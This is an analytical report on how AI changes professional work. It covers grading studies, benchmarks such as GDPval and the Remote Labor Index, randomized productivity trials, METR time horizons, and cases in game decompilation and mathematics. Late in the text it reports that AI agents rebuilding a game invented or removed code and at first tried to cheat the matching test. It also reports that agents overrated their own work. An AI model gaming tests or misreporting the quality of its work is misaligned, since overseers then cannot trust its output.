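Pay can rise when automation removes the easier parts of a job and fall when it removes the expert parts. Autor and Thompson add that employment moves in the opposite direction because the number of people who qualify for the job changes. Computers took over routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks, leaving accounting clerks with problem-solving and inventory clerks with counting and stocking.

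| US occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson found this pattern across 303 occupations by comparing the US government's task lists from 1977 and 2018. They rated a task as more expert if its description used rarer, more specialised words. In a more recent example Thompson gave to MIT Sloan, satellite navigation replaced the detailed knowledge of local streets that taxi drivers used to need, which led to lower wages and many more drivers.

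Producing a first draft can be the expert part of a job or the tedious part. If the need for drawing skill kept most people out of illustration, image generators may make illustrators' expertise less valuable, as navigation tools did for taxi drivers. Art directors would keep their expertise, which lies in choosing images. Engineers look more like the accounting clerks, since AI takes on documentation and standard calculations but leaves them the judgement needed to sign off on the work. For scientists, the effect depends on the field. Writing statistical code is a supporting task for a biologist but the core expertise of a statistician, so the same tool could make the biologist's expertise more valuable and the statistician's less.

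The effects of automation can also differ between people in the same occupation. In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2025) estimated workers' skills from long-running US survey data and projected how automation by language models would affect their pay. In their projections for highly exposed office jobs, people who were best at processing information left and lost income, while those who were better with customers and coordination gained. These projections and Autor and Thompson's history both assume that the remaining tasks stay together in one job. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, notes that firms can instead split those tasks between jobs. A design agency could hire one person to generate layouts and another to talk to clients.

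### Average and concentrated exposure

If AI does half of every task in one occupation and half of the tasks entirely in another, the two occupations have the same average exposure. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, argue that the second occupation should do better, because its workers can move their time to the tasks AI doesn't do.

They used online résumés to find out what AI applications each firm was building, and compared these with O\*NET tasks. When average exposure rose by one standard deviation, an occupation's share of its firm's employment fell by about 14%. When the concentration of exposure rose by one standard deviation, with the average unchanged, the share rose by about 8%. Overall effects on employment were small, partly because firms that adopted AI also grew. The data end in 2023, so they describe earlier machine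 learning much more than generative AI. The researchers also assume that an application resembling a task replaces it.

Engineers' exposure seems to be concentrated in calculations and reports, while site visits and prototypes are less exposed. Yet Hampole and colleagues estimate that engineering, business and financial occupations lost the most, about 2% to 2.5% of their share of employment over five years, so concentration didn't fully protect them. A biologist who divides the week between writing and the laboratory also has concentrated exposure. A graphic designer who works entirely on screen has fewer other tasks to shift to, apart from dealing with clients.

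The rubric is a poor measure of how concentrated exposure is within an occupation. By GPT-4's labels, exposure looks as evenly spread across a medical scientist's tasks as across a graphic designer's, even though the scientist spends part of the week in a laboratory.

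## Expert grading of AI output across occupations

How much time AI drafts save depends on how often they are usable and how long poor ones take to fix. Exposure raters have to guess both from a task description, without seeing any output. Several research teams have instead given the work to AI models and asked people who know the job to grade the results. The grades suggest that AI produces usable drafts, but creative, technical and scientific work ranks very differently by these grades than by exposure.

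### Sixty thousand graded answers

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at the MIT FutureTech research group ran the largest of these studies, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. By July 2026 they had collected 60,845 grades for answers that 41 language models gave to examples of 6,648 O\*NET tasks.

GPT-4 first selected the O\*NET tasks on which it estimated a language model could save at least 10% of the time, about 63% of the list. GPT-5 then wrote concrete examples of those tasks, each about 150 words long, that included all the necessary information and required only text as output. Five of the 41 models answered each example in up to 700 words. A person with at least six months' experience in the occupation then confirmed that the example was realistic and graded all five answers. The researchers did not tell the graders that AI had written the answers. They discarded and replaced about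 43% of the data, for example when people failed attention checks or gave implausible working times, so some careless grades probably remain.

Graders used a scale from 1 to 9 for how a hypothetical manager would see the answer.

| Score | Meaning | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Needs substantial or complete rework | At most 10% |
| 4–6 | Useful after editing | 30–40% |
| 7 | Usable as delivered, meets the minimum | 10.3% |
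| 8 | Usable as delivered, as good as an average worker's | 22.7% |
| 9 | Usable as delivered, better than an average worker's | 27.0% |

Together, the last three rows mean that 60% of answers were usable as delivered. About half (49.7%) were at least as good as an average worker's. The range for scores of 4 to 6 follows from two published figures. The first is that 40% of answers scored below 7. The second is that the tenth percentile was 4, so no more than 10% scored below 4.

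At least nine in ten answers therefore gave a worker something to use, which is good evidence that AI can produce usable drafts for short written tasks. The grades are less informative about refinement, because a score of 5 could mean two minutes of editing or two hours. In the time model, that difference can determine whether AI halves the time a task takes or saves almost none.

The 60% is also an average across models of very different sizes, released between June 2023 and August 2025. For the best models of each quarter, the success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the fitted trend has held, a leading model released at the end of 2026 would succeed on about 81% of such tasks. By 2030 the trend reaches 88% to 97%, depending on the length of the task. Mertens and colleagues treat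 these projections as an upper bound, because growth in computing power may slow.

Longer tasks were only slightly harder. Across all 41 models, the fitted probability that an answer is usable as delivered is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(1.02 − 0.27 log₁₀T))

where T is the number of minutes the task takes a person. This gives 63% for a one-hour task and 57% for a ten-hour one. Earlier tests on software and research problems had found a slope four times as steep. Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task may explain the difference, since those problems tend to have one right answer, while many documents can be good enough in different ways.

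### Where the occupation groups fall

Ranked by the share of answers that were usable as delivered, the occupation groups come out almost in reverse order of their exposure.

| Occupation group | Usable as delivered | Average hours by hand | Number of grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 | 920 |
| Construction and extraction | 68.4% | 12.1 | 665 |
| Healthcare support | 68.0% | 1.3 | 1,060 |
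| Farming, fishing and forestry | 68.0% | 4.5 | 175 |
| Production | 67.9% | 3.3 | 1,425 |
| Building and grounds cleaning | 66.8% | 6.6 | 355 |
| Transportation | 66.0% | 1.4 | 1,110 |
| Personal care and service | 65.5% | 2.9 | 1,770 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 64.9% | 3.8 | 5,235 |
| Protective service | 64.9% | 5.8 | 925 |
| Food preparation and serving | 64.8% | 2.4 | 1,275 |
| Office and administrative | 63.9% | 3.2 | 5,680 |
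| Sales | 62.6% | 4.8 | 2,965 |
| Community and social service | 61.5% | 11.2 | 2,015 |
| Education and library | 61.0% | 7.5 | 6,050 |
| Arts, design and media | 57.4% | 14.1 | 3,955 |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 | 6,510 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 | 5,755 |
| Business and financial | 55.6% | 13.7 | 5,925 |
| Architecture and engineering | 55.1% | 21.3 | 2,725 |
| Life, physical and social science | 54.8% | 16.3 | 3,750 |
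| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 | 600 |

Computing has the highest average score on the 2023 rubric but shares 18th place here, two places below arts, design and media. Engineering is 20th and science 21st. Construction is second, though it scores close to zero on most exposure measures.

Most of this reversal comes from the screening. GPT-4 removed tasks that a language model couldn't help with, and GPT-5 wrote only examples that a text answer could complete. The graders saw no bricklaying, so the construction figure presumably describes records, estimates and safety instructions. Unlike an exposure index, the table therefore shows only how often AI's answers are good enough to use on the tasks it can address.

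Estimating how much of a job AI can do requires both the share of tasks that pass the screen and the share of AI answers that are usable. If 15% of a bricklayer's tasks pass and 68% of the answers are usable, AI can complete about 10% of the bricklayer's tasks. If 90% of a programmer's tasks pass and 56% of the answers are usable, AI can complete about 50% of the programmer's tasks. The 15% and 90% are invented, but they illustrate how programming can rank higher than bricklaying on exposure and lower on graded quality.

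Task length accounts for part of the remaining gap. Examples from engineering and computing took people more than 20 hours on average, against about 3 for office work. Based on the overall trend, that difference would produce about 5 of the 8 percentage points that separate computing from office work. A tenfold increase in length lowers the success rate by about 8 points in engineering but only 3 in office work.

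Success on legal tasks didn't fall as they got longer, so length doesn't explain why legal work comes last. Lawyers may grade more strictly, since one wrong citation can make a memo unusable. The legal figure comes from only 600 grades of 120 examples, so it is less certain than the figures for the large groups.

The results still partly fit the draft-and-refine explanation, because people had more left to do in technical and scientific fields. About 45% of answers in computing, engineering and science needed editing or rework, compared with 36% in office work. The test was too limited to show much about creative work. Models could return only text, so the arts figure covers what designers write but not what they draw.

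### AI deliverables against a professional's

OpenAI's *GDPval* tests AI on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. These are the mainly digital occupations with the largest total pay in those sectors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built 1,320 tasks from their own work, including work with drawings, slides, spreadsheets, audio and video. For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared unlabelled deliverables from AI and from a professional, and said which they preferred.

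In the first results, published in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying in 47.6% of comparisons. It did especially well on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. The most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was that they didn't follow the instructions fully, while for GPT-5 it was formatting errors. Two experts judging the same pair agreed only 71% of the time, so many individual verdicts depended on who was grading. Some models also have a recognisable style, so the comparisons weren't perfectly blind.

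*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026), a study of how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy, has since run the same 220 tasks with a much newer model, GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In place of expert graders, a second language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared the results with the professionals' work. It agreed with expert reviewers in 23 of 32 sample cases, about as often as experts agree with one another.

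| Occupation group | Tasks | GLM 5.2 won or tied | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 10 | 96% | 87–100% |
| Computer and mathematical | 5 | 80% | 40–100% |
| Management | 35 | 79% | 62–92% |
| Architecture and engineering | 10 | 69% | 38–91% |
| Community and social service | 5 | 60% | 20–100% |
| Legal | 5 | 60% | 20–100% |
| Protective service | 10 | 60% | 21–99% |
| Business and financial | 30 | 57% | 38–75% |
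| Sales | 40 | 55% | 35–74% |
| Arts, design and media | 25 | 46% | 28–66% |
| Production | 5 | 40% | 0–80% |
| Office and administrative | 25 | 38% | 16–62% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 15 | 28% | 8–63% |

These rates average about 58% when weighted by the economic size of the groups. Computing and engineering are near the top and office work is near the bottom, the opposite of what Mertens and colleagues found. But most of these differences could be due to chance. The computing figure, for example, comes from five tasks in a single occupation, and GLM 5.2 matched or beat the professional on four of them. The table can support the claim that AI matches professionals on a wide range of digital work, but it has too few tasks per group to rank the groups reliably.

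None of the 44 occupations in *GDPval* belongs to the science group, so it provides no evidence about scientists. A newer test covers some scientific fields. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that fields shouldn't be chosen by their share of GDP, because many tasks can't justify the price of the best models. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect those models to matter most, including biology, materials science, chip design and software engineering. GPT-6.2 Astra led in November 2026 despite doing badly at software engineering. The benchmark deliberately leaves out fields such as government and real estate, so it can't show whether AI is better suited to scientific work than to work in those fields.

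AI models also score highly on longer assignments in professional services. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists a score of 75.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 on tasks that take several hours in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5%, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

All of these tests begin with a complete request. OpenAI's *GDPval* excludes work that depends on extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. On the job, an accountant whose figures don't add up has to find out whom to ask, but in *GDPval* the attached files already contain the answer.

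### Whole freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index* covers 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. They represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, or about 25 hours and $580 per project. Many are creative or technical, such as architectural plans, 3D models, animations, graphic design and web applications. Human judges compare the AI's version of each project with what a paid professional delivered. Because clients usually want finished work, a project counts as automated only if the AI's version is at least as good.

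The best system managed 2.5% of projects (6 of 240) when the index came out in late 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% (38 projects) for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. For November, Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) gives 41.3% (99 projects) for Claude Fable 5.2, about 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The leading system's rate has doubled about four times in a year and can double only once more, since it cannot exceed 100%.

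AI can therefore now complete about two in five of these projects to a professional standard without human help. Among the rest, the index doesn't distinguish nearly acceptable work from useless work, so it doesn't measure how much a person would have to refine it.

The examples from July show that a quick look can miss flaws in AI work. One client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a different stone. Claude Fable 5's version was much better than those of earlier models, but the center considered it unprofessional because the prongs were crude. Another client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was misshapen and had no textures.

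AI judges often made this kind of mistake. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human graders, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. The rates Zeinali and colleagues got with Gemini as the judge could be too high for the same reason, although most *GDPval* deliverables are documents, which are easier to inspect than 3D models.

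AI's success rate was flat or rose slightly with the number of hours a project took professionals, which agrees with the nearly flat slope that Mertens and colleagues found for text. Transcribing music is quick for a skilled person, but the models still couldn't do it in July. They took minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours.

The projects are still simpler than most commissions because the AI system gets the brief and the files, works alone and hands in a result. A real client may answer questions halfway through, reject the first version or discover from it that they wanted something else. An engineering or architectural job can also last for months and involve several firms, and a 25-hour project doesn't test whether a system could keep track of such a job.

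### One research group's own tasks

The staff of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on their own jobs, so they knew what each piece of work was for, which outside graders seldom do. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks that range from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch graded them by the standard it expects of its human staff. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported an average score of 65% for the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

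Hong (2026) published newer results in November in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models analysed a data centre to a level Epoch would accept from a contractor.

An average of 82% without a single complete success is consistent with models producing good drafts that people still have to finish. On the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking them to choose between versions wouldn't have solved the problem. Eleven tasks at one small organisation are too few for a general estimate, but they include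 the research and design work for which exposure indices disagree most.

Other researchers have found the same weakness and partly corrected it. The Center for AI Safety found that agents overrated their own deliverables, so it added a second agent that reviews each one as a demanding client would and sends it back for changes. OpenAI's researchers told GPT-5 to check its files carefully and to look at them as images. It then inspected its work as images in 97% of runs, up from 15%, and together with some technical changes this raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. It also stopped leaving black squares in PDFs, which had spoiled more than half of them. Some of the human refinement recorded in older studies may therefore become unnecessary once systems review their own drafts properly.

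### Professionals who already use AI

Most of these studies compare AI with a person working without it, though many professionals now use AI. Zeinali and colleagues also had deliverables for the *GDPval* tasks from experts who had worked with Claude. Those experts took about 23% less time on average than experts without AI, and GLM 5.2 matched or beat their work only about half as often as it did the work of experts without AI. When it matched the experts who used Claude, it finished in about 84% less time than they did.

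The lower win rate suggests that an expert who refines AI output produces better work than a model does alone. But part of the gap may have other causes. The experts with AI used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, which may be better at these tasks than GLM 5.2, and they weren't the same people as the experts who worked without AI. To isolate the human contribution, a study would need to compare what Claude produces alone with what the same experts produce using it.

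## Controlled experiments in writing, design and programming

Randomized trials assign people by chance to work with or without AI, so researchers can attribute differences in time or quality to the tool. Grading AI's output measures how good its work is on its own, while a trial also captures the work people do to prompt it and to read and fix what it produces. The trials support the claim that AI halves the time needed for short, generic writing and small new programs. For other tasks, the savings have mostly been smaller, and sometimes there have been none.

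### Professional writing in 2023

Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 453 college-educated marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, human resources professionals and managers in January and February 2023. Each did two writing tasks from their own occupation, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate e-mail, designed to take 20 to 30 minutes. Between the tasks, half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it for the second. The others signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups had the same extra step. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the texts from 1 to 7 without knowing which group had written them, and participants earned bonuses for good grades.

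The control group took 27 minutes on average to complete the second task. The ChatGPT group took 11 minutes less, a saving of about 40%, and its grades were 18% higher. The saving was less than half, but not everyone followed their assignment. About 80% of the ChatGPT group used the tool, as did 10% to 20% of the control group, so the assignment determined use for 60% to 70% of participants. If the whole effect came from them, they saved 16 to 18 minutes each, or about 58% to 68% of the time. The trial therefore supports the rubric's label of direct exposure for this kind of writing, even though GPT-3.5 was weaker than the model the rubric's raters had in mind.

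Nearly all of the time saved was in drafting. In the March 2023 version of Noy and Zhang's study, participants said that without ChatGPT they spent about a quarter of their time on brainstorming, half on a rough draft and a quarter on editing. With ChatGPT, the share spent on drafting fell by more than half and the share spent on editing more than doubled. In minutes, drafting fell from about 13 to 4 or less, while editing rose from about 7 to more than 8.

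Snapshots of the texts, taken every minute, suggest that people edited much less than that. Participants who said they had edited were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in a large block of text, and most were active for two minutes or less. The snapshots would miss time spent reading the draft or rewording a prompt, which participants may have counted as editing.

Editing ChatGPT's output didn't improve the texts. A third of the ChatGPT group said they had submitted its first output unedited (68% in the March version of the paper), and 53% said they had edited it. The time people spent after pasting the output didn't correlate with their grades, and people who used ChatGPT got no higher grades than raw ChatGPT output, which the researchers also had graded. But the tasks left little to refine, because they didn't require precise facts or knowledge of a particular company.

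Unlike the tasks in the experiment, real work often requires knowledge of specific customers and products. Two weeks after the experiment, 34% of the ChatGPT group had used the tool in their job in the past week, compared with 18% of the control group. About a third of the non-users said it wasn't useful to them, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or products. In MIT's *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks*, Noy expects smaller savings in real jobs because people have to check facts and write prompts.

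Weaker writers gained most from ChatGPT. Those with a low grade on the first task gained one or two points and saved about 10 minutes, while those with a high grade saved about as much time and kept their grade. The correlation between a person's two grades was 0.41 in the control group but only 0.14 with ChatGPT. Much of this levelling may come from "passive pasting", del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' term for submitting AI output with little or no change. If everyone hands in ChatGPT's prose, the grades no longer measure the writers' own skill. The trial therefore shows that ChatGPT can substitute for a weak writer's skill, but not that it improves that skill.

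### Writing with more care

Newer experiments have found much smaller time savings when people had a reason to work on the text themselves. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) describes two experiments in which people wrote with or without an AI assistant, as assigned, and were paid for either originality or technical quality. The researchers wanted to isolate AI's effect on the writing itself because others had already studied its effect on finding ideas.

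In the first experiment, people with AI wrote for 18.6 minutes, about 10% less than the 20.6 minutes for people without it. The researchers suggest that the rewards for quality discouraged participants from relying on AI, and that reading, judging and revising its output took effort. But Noy and Zhang also paid for quality and still measured a 40% reduction in time, so the rewards can't fully explain the small difference. The later experiment had a fixed time limit, which may have hidden part of the effect by cutting off the slowest writers in both groups.

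AI can also slow people down while improving their work. *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* (2026) tested a browser extension that helps people write replies to hate speech. Nine of the ten participants took longer with it, and average writing time rose by 54%, but other people rated the assisted replies higher on all five measures. The researchers think participants may have spent the extra time comparing suggestions, experimenting or revising, but they didn't record enough detail to tell. Ten people are too few for a reliable estimate.

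Still, the result points to a limit of the exposure rubric, which counts only time savings. A writer who uses AI to produce three versions and then combines the best parts may save no time. The rubric would count that task as unexposed, although AI has changed how the writer does it.

### Similar ideas, and the evidence on design

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which people who used AI for creative writing tended to adopt similar suggestions, an effect known as "creative convergence". Each story may be good, but the stories become more alike. The rubric's condition of equal quality doesn't capture this, because a grader or client who sees one slogan can't tell that three competitors have nearly the same one. Such similarity matters little for a routine report but a great deal for advertising, where the point is to stand out.

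Users in the studies that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed also said that revising AI drafts could make them less creative and make the text feel less like their own. Measuring only the time a task takes misses these drawbacks.

The controlled trials in their review focused on basic writing, some programming and mathematics, debating and classification, so they can't show that AI halves the time needed to make a logo, a page layout or a video. Better evidence would come from trials that give professional designers real briefs and measure the time until the client approves the result.

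The time a tool appears to save depends on how much of the job a trial measures. In an invented example, a designer spends two hours agreeing on the brief, four hours making a poster and two hours on the client's changes. An image generator cuts the four hours to half an hour. Timing only the making would show a saving of 88%, while timing the whole job would show 44%, just under the rubric's threshold. If the client then asked for another hour of changes because new versions seem easy to make, the saving on the whole job would fall to 31%.

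### Programming

In early trials, generative AI usually sped up coding. GitHub ran the best-known trial, in which programmers had to write a small web server in JavaScript. Those with Copilot, GitHub's programming assistant, took less than half as long as those without it. That result meets the rubric's threshold, but the task was a small new program, so nobody had to understand existing code or fit in with it.

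METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large, mature projects for five years on average (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). One participant, who describes the experience on domenic.me, worked on jsdom, which reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript. The developers listed 246 tasks, and the researchers randomly chose whether AI was allowed for each. When it was, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI.

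Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Self-reported time savings can therefore be unreliable, even when they come from experts who have just finished the work.

Screen recordings showed that with AI, the developers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time prompting, waiting and reviewing output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Under the time model, a tool whose drafts are usable only 44% of the time can't halve the time a task takes if people redo the failures by hand, however quickly they check the drafts. The comparison is rough, because one task involves many suggestions.

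The developers' expertise also made it harder for AI to save them time. Someone who knows the code well can do the task quickly by hand, so the same amount of checking uses up more of any possible saving. The least skilled writers gained most in Noy and Zhang's trial, perhaps for a similar reason.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the original study, and more than 800 tasks. It published the results in February (METR, 2026).

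| Developers | Tools from | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the original trial | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of them, tested again | Late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 newly recruited | Late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, and neither extends to a halving of task time. But METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the speedup. Many developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

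The missing tasks could change the average a lot. Suppose AI saves 10% on the tasks that developers submit and 80% on the fifth of their work that they keep out of the trial. The trial would measure a saving of 10%, but the true saving would be 24% (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 80%).

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some support for this in the same data. AI saved developers 6% of their time overall, but 12% on tasks where they had predicted a substantial saving before they knew whether they could use it. The developer who gained most saved only an estimated 25%, and that figure is likely to be partly luck because it is the highest of 57 estimates.

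Task time has become harder to measure. Some developers start an AI agent on one task and work on another while they wait, so it's unclear how much time each task takes. Others told METR that the finished work differed with and without AI, for example in how much documentation or how many tests they wrote. METR believes AI sped up developers more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

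### How long a task AI can do alone

METR also tests AI without a human partner. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the models on the same tasks. If a model succeeds on half of the tasks that take people about an hour, its horizon is one hour.

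The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested. The 2025 trial of experienced developers therefore tested tools far weaker than those on sale today.

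A horizon of 27 hours means that AI fails half of its attempts at tasks that take people 27 hours, not that it saves 27 hours of work. In the time model, if half of the drafts are usable and people redo the rest by hand, the expected time halves only if prompting and checking take no time. If repairing a failed draft takes half as long as doing the task by hand, the worker can spend a quarter of the manual time, or nearly seven of the 27 hours, on prompting and checking and still halve the total. METR's software identifies failed attempts immediately, but a worker without such a check would have to find out which ones failed.

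Several analysts have questioned the precision of METR's time horizon figures. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changes by less than 10% however one treats the human times. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With such an error, a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

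Some doublings of an AI's time horizon are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as difficult for AI as tasks that take them 30, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Growth since 2025 has been in the harder range, which makes it more impressive than a straight line on METR's chart suggests.

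The larger uncertainty is about work that software can't check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the judgement-based tasks in METR's November update. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

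One reason is that AI developers rely on reinforcement learning, and rewards are easy to set up for code and mathematics but hard where success is vague or takes months to confirm. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

Even in software and research, everyday requests are harder than test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with what OpenAI and Google report about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap presumably arises because a colleague's request is vaguer than a test question and has no answer key. The comparison casts more doubt on forecasts based on the benchmarks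 than on the benchmarks themselves, which measure performance on clearly specified tasks.

### Rebuilding old games

A group of hobbyists has recently shown how much AI can do when a machine checks every draft. A program called a compiler turns programmers' source code into the machine instructions that customers buy. Decompilation reverses this by working out source code from the finished product. In a "matching" decompilation, the new code must compile into a file byte-for-byte identical to the original.

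Decompiling a game of moderate size used to take volunteers years. In October 2026 the administrator of decomp.dev, a site where volunteers tracked their progress, announced that it would close because AI had "broken" the community side of the work. Koebler (2026) reports in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that recent models, such as GPT-6 Astra, have made decompiling a game trivially easy.

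TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that byte-for-byte matching suits AI agents because they can check their work against a pass-or-fail test repeatedly, for hours, without a person grading the result. It adds that volunteers had already spent five or six years on many of the games in the news, and that AI largely finished the last stretch, where such projects used to stall. Comparing a few weeks of AI work with years of human work therefore overstates the time saved on those games.

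The developer Maurice Heumann learned the value of the check after starting without it. *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes how he and several helpers set AI agents to rebuild a first-person shooter. In the first month, three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it. They decompiled about 80% of the game, which started up, showed its menu and loaded maps.

The code was very readable, but wrong. Agents had invented some logic and removed other parts as unnecessary. They had replaced a simple memory lookup with one many times slower. The reviewing agent let such changes through, partly because it accepted the other agents' justifications in their comments. Heumann concludes that he had never properly defined what counted as correct, so the reviewer had nothing to judge against. Anyone who assessed the draft by reading it or launching the game would have rated it highly.

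Heumann then added an automatic test to check whether each rebuilt function matched the original. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* reports that the agents at first tried to cheat the test. After three months, 99% of the game's functions were present, 83% matched the original, and the game was fully playable. Heumann put the cost at about €1,200 with subscriptions, or at least $200,000 without them.

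Heumann ran no control group and published no record of his hours, but it seems safe to assume he saved far more than half the time on work that used to take teams years. People still had a lot to do, though little of it was checking code line by line. Heumann spent much of the project refining a document on how the agents should work, which they had to reread every hour because they tended to drift off task. He also had to realize that he needed the test. The administrator of decomp.dev also says AI speeds up the process when it has the right guidance, human input and code reviews, but complains of people who use it to rush out barely functional versions of games.

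Few programming jobs have an existing program to check the new code against. The AI-written clones of Adobe and Microsoft Office programs that appeared in the same weeks are an intermediate case. Their makers could see from the existing products what each function should do, but they had no byte-for-byte check, and Koebler describes the results as mostly functional.

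## Case evidence from mathematics, science and engineering

AI agents could rebuild old games because a machine could compare each version with the original byte for byte and reject any that didn't match. Proof-checking software gives mathematicians a similar test, and since October 2026 AI systems have settled some of the best-known open problems in mathematics and computer science. Laboratory scientists and most engineers have no such test. Randomized trials are scarce in all three fields, so the evidence comes mainly from documented cases and AI companies' records of their own research.

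One verified case shows that AI can do a task, but not how often it succeeds, because companies announce successes and seldom list failures. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, was surprised that a conjecture bearing his name was missing from a large batch of results OpenAI released in early October. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he assumes that OpenAI had tried it, but nobody outside the company can count such attempts. Time savings are also hard to calculate for open problems, because the time model compares AI with the hours a person needs, and no person had solved them.

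### What a proof checker can establish

Most of these results rely on Lean, a proof checker. A person or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and Lean checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier theorems, rejecting the proof if there is any gap.

Human experts sometimes miss gaps that Lean would catch. In 2019 Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein released a proof of the same conjecture. Aaronson's update to his blog post about it, *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, explains that they withdrew the proof after another mathematician, Paata Ivanishvili, found an apparently fatal flaw in one lemma.

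Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. For example, a theorem may be meant to cover all functions of a certain kind whose values vary. If the formal definition accidentally admits only constant functions, the theorem holds trivially and Lean accepts the proof, but the result is worthless. Someone therefore has to read the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

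### Faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths

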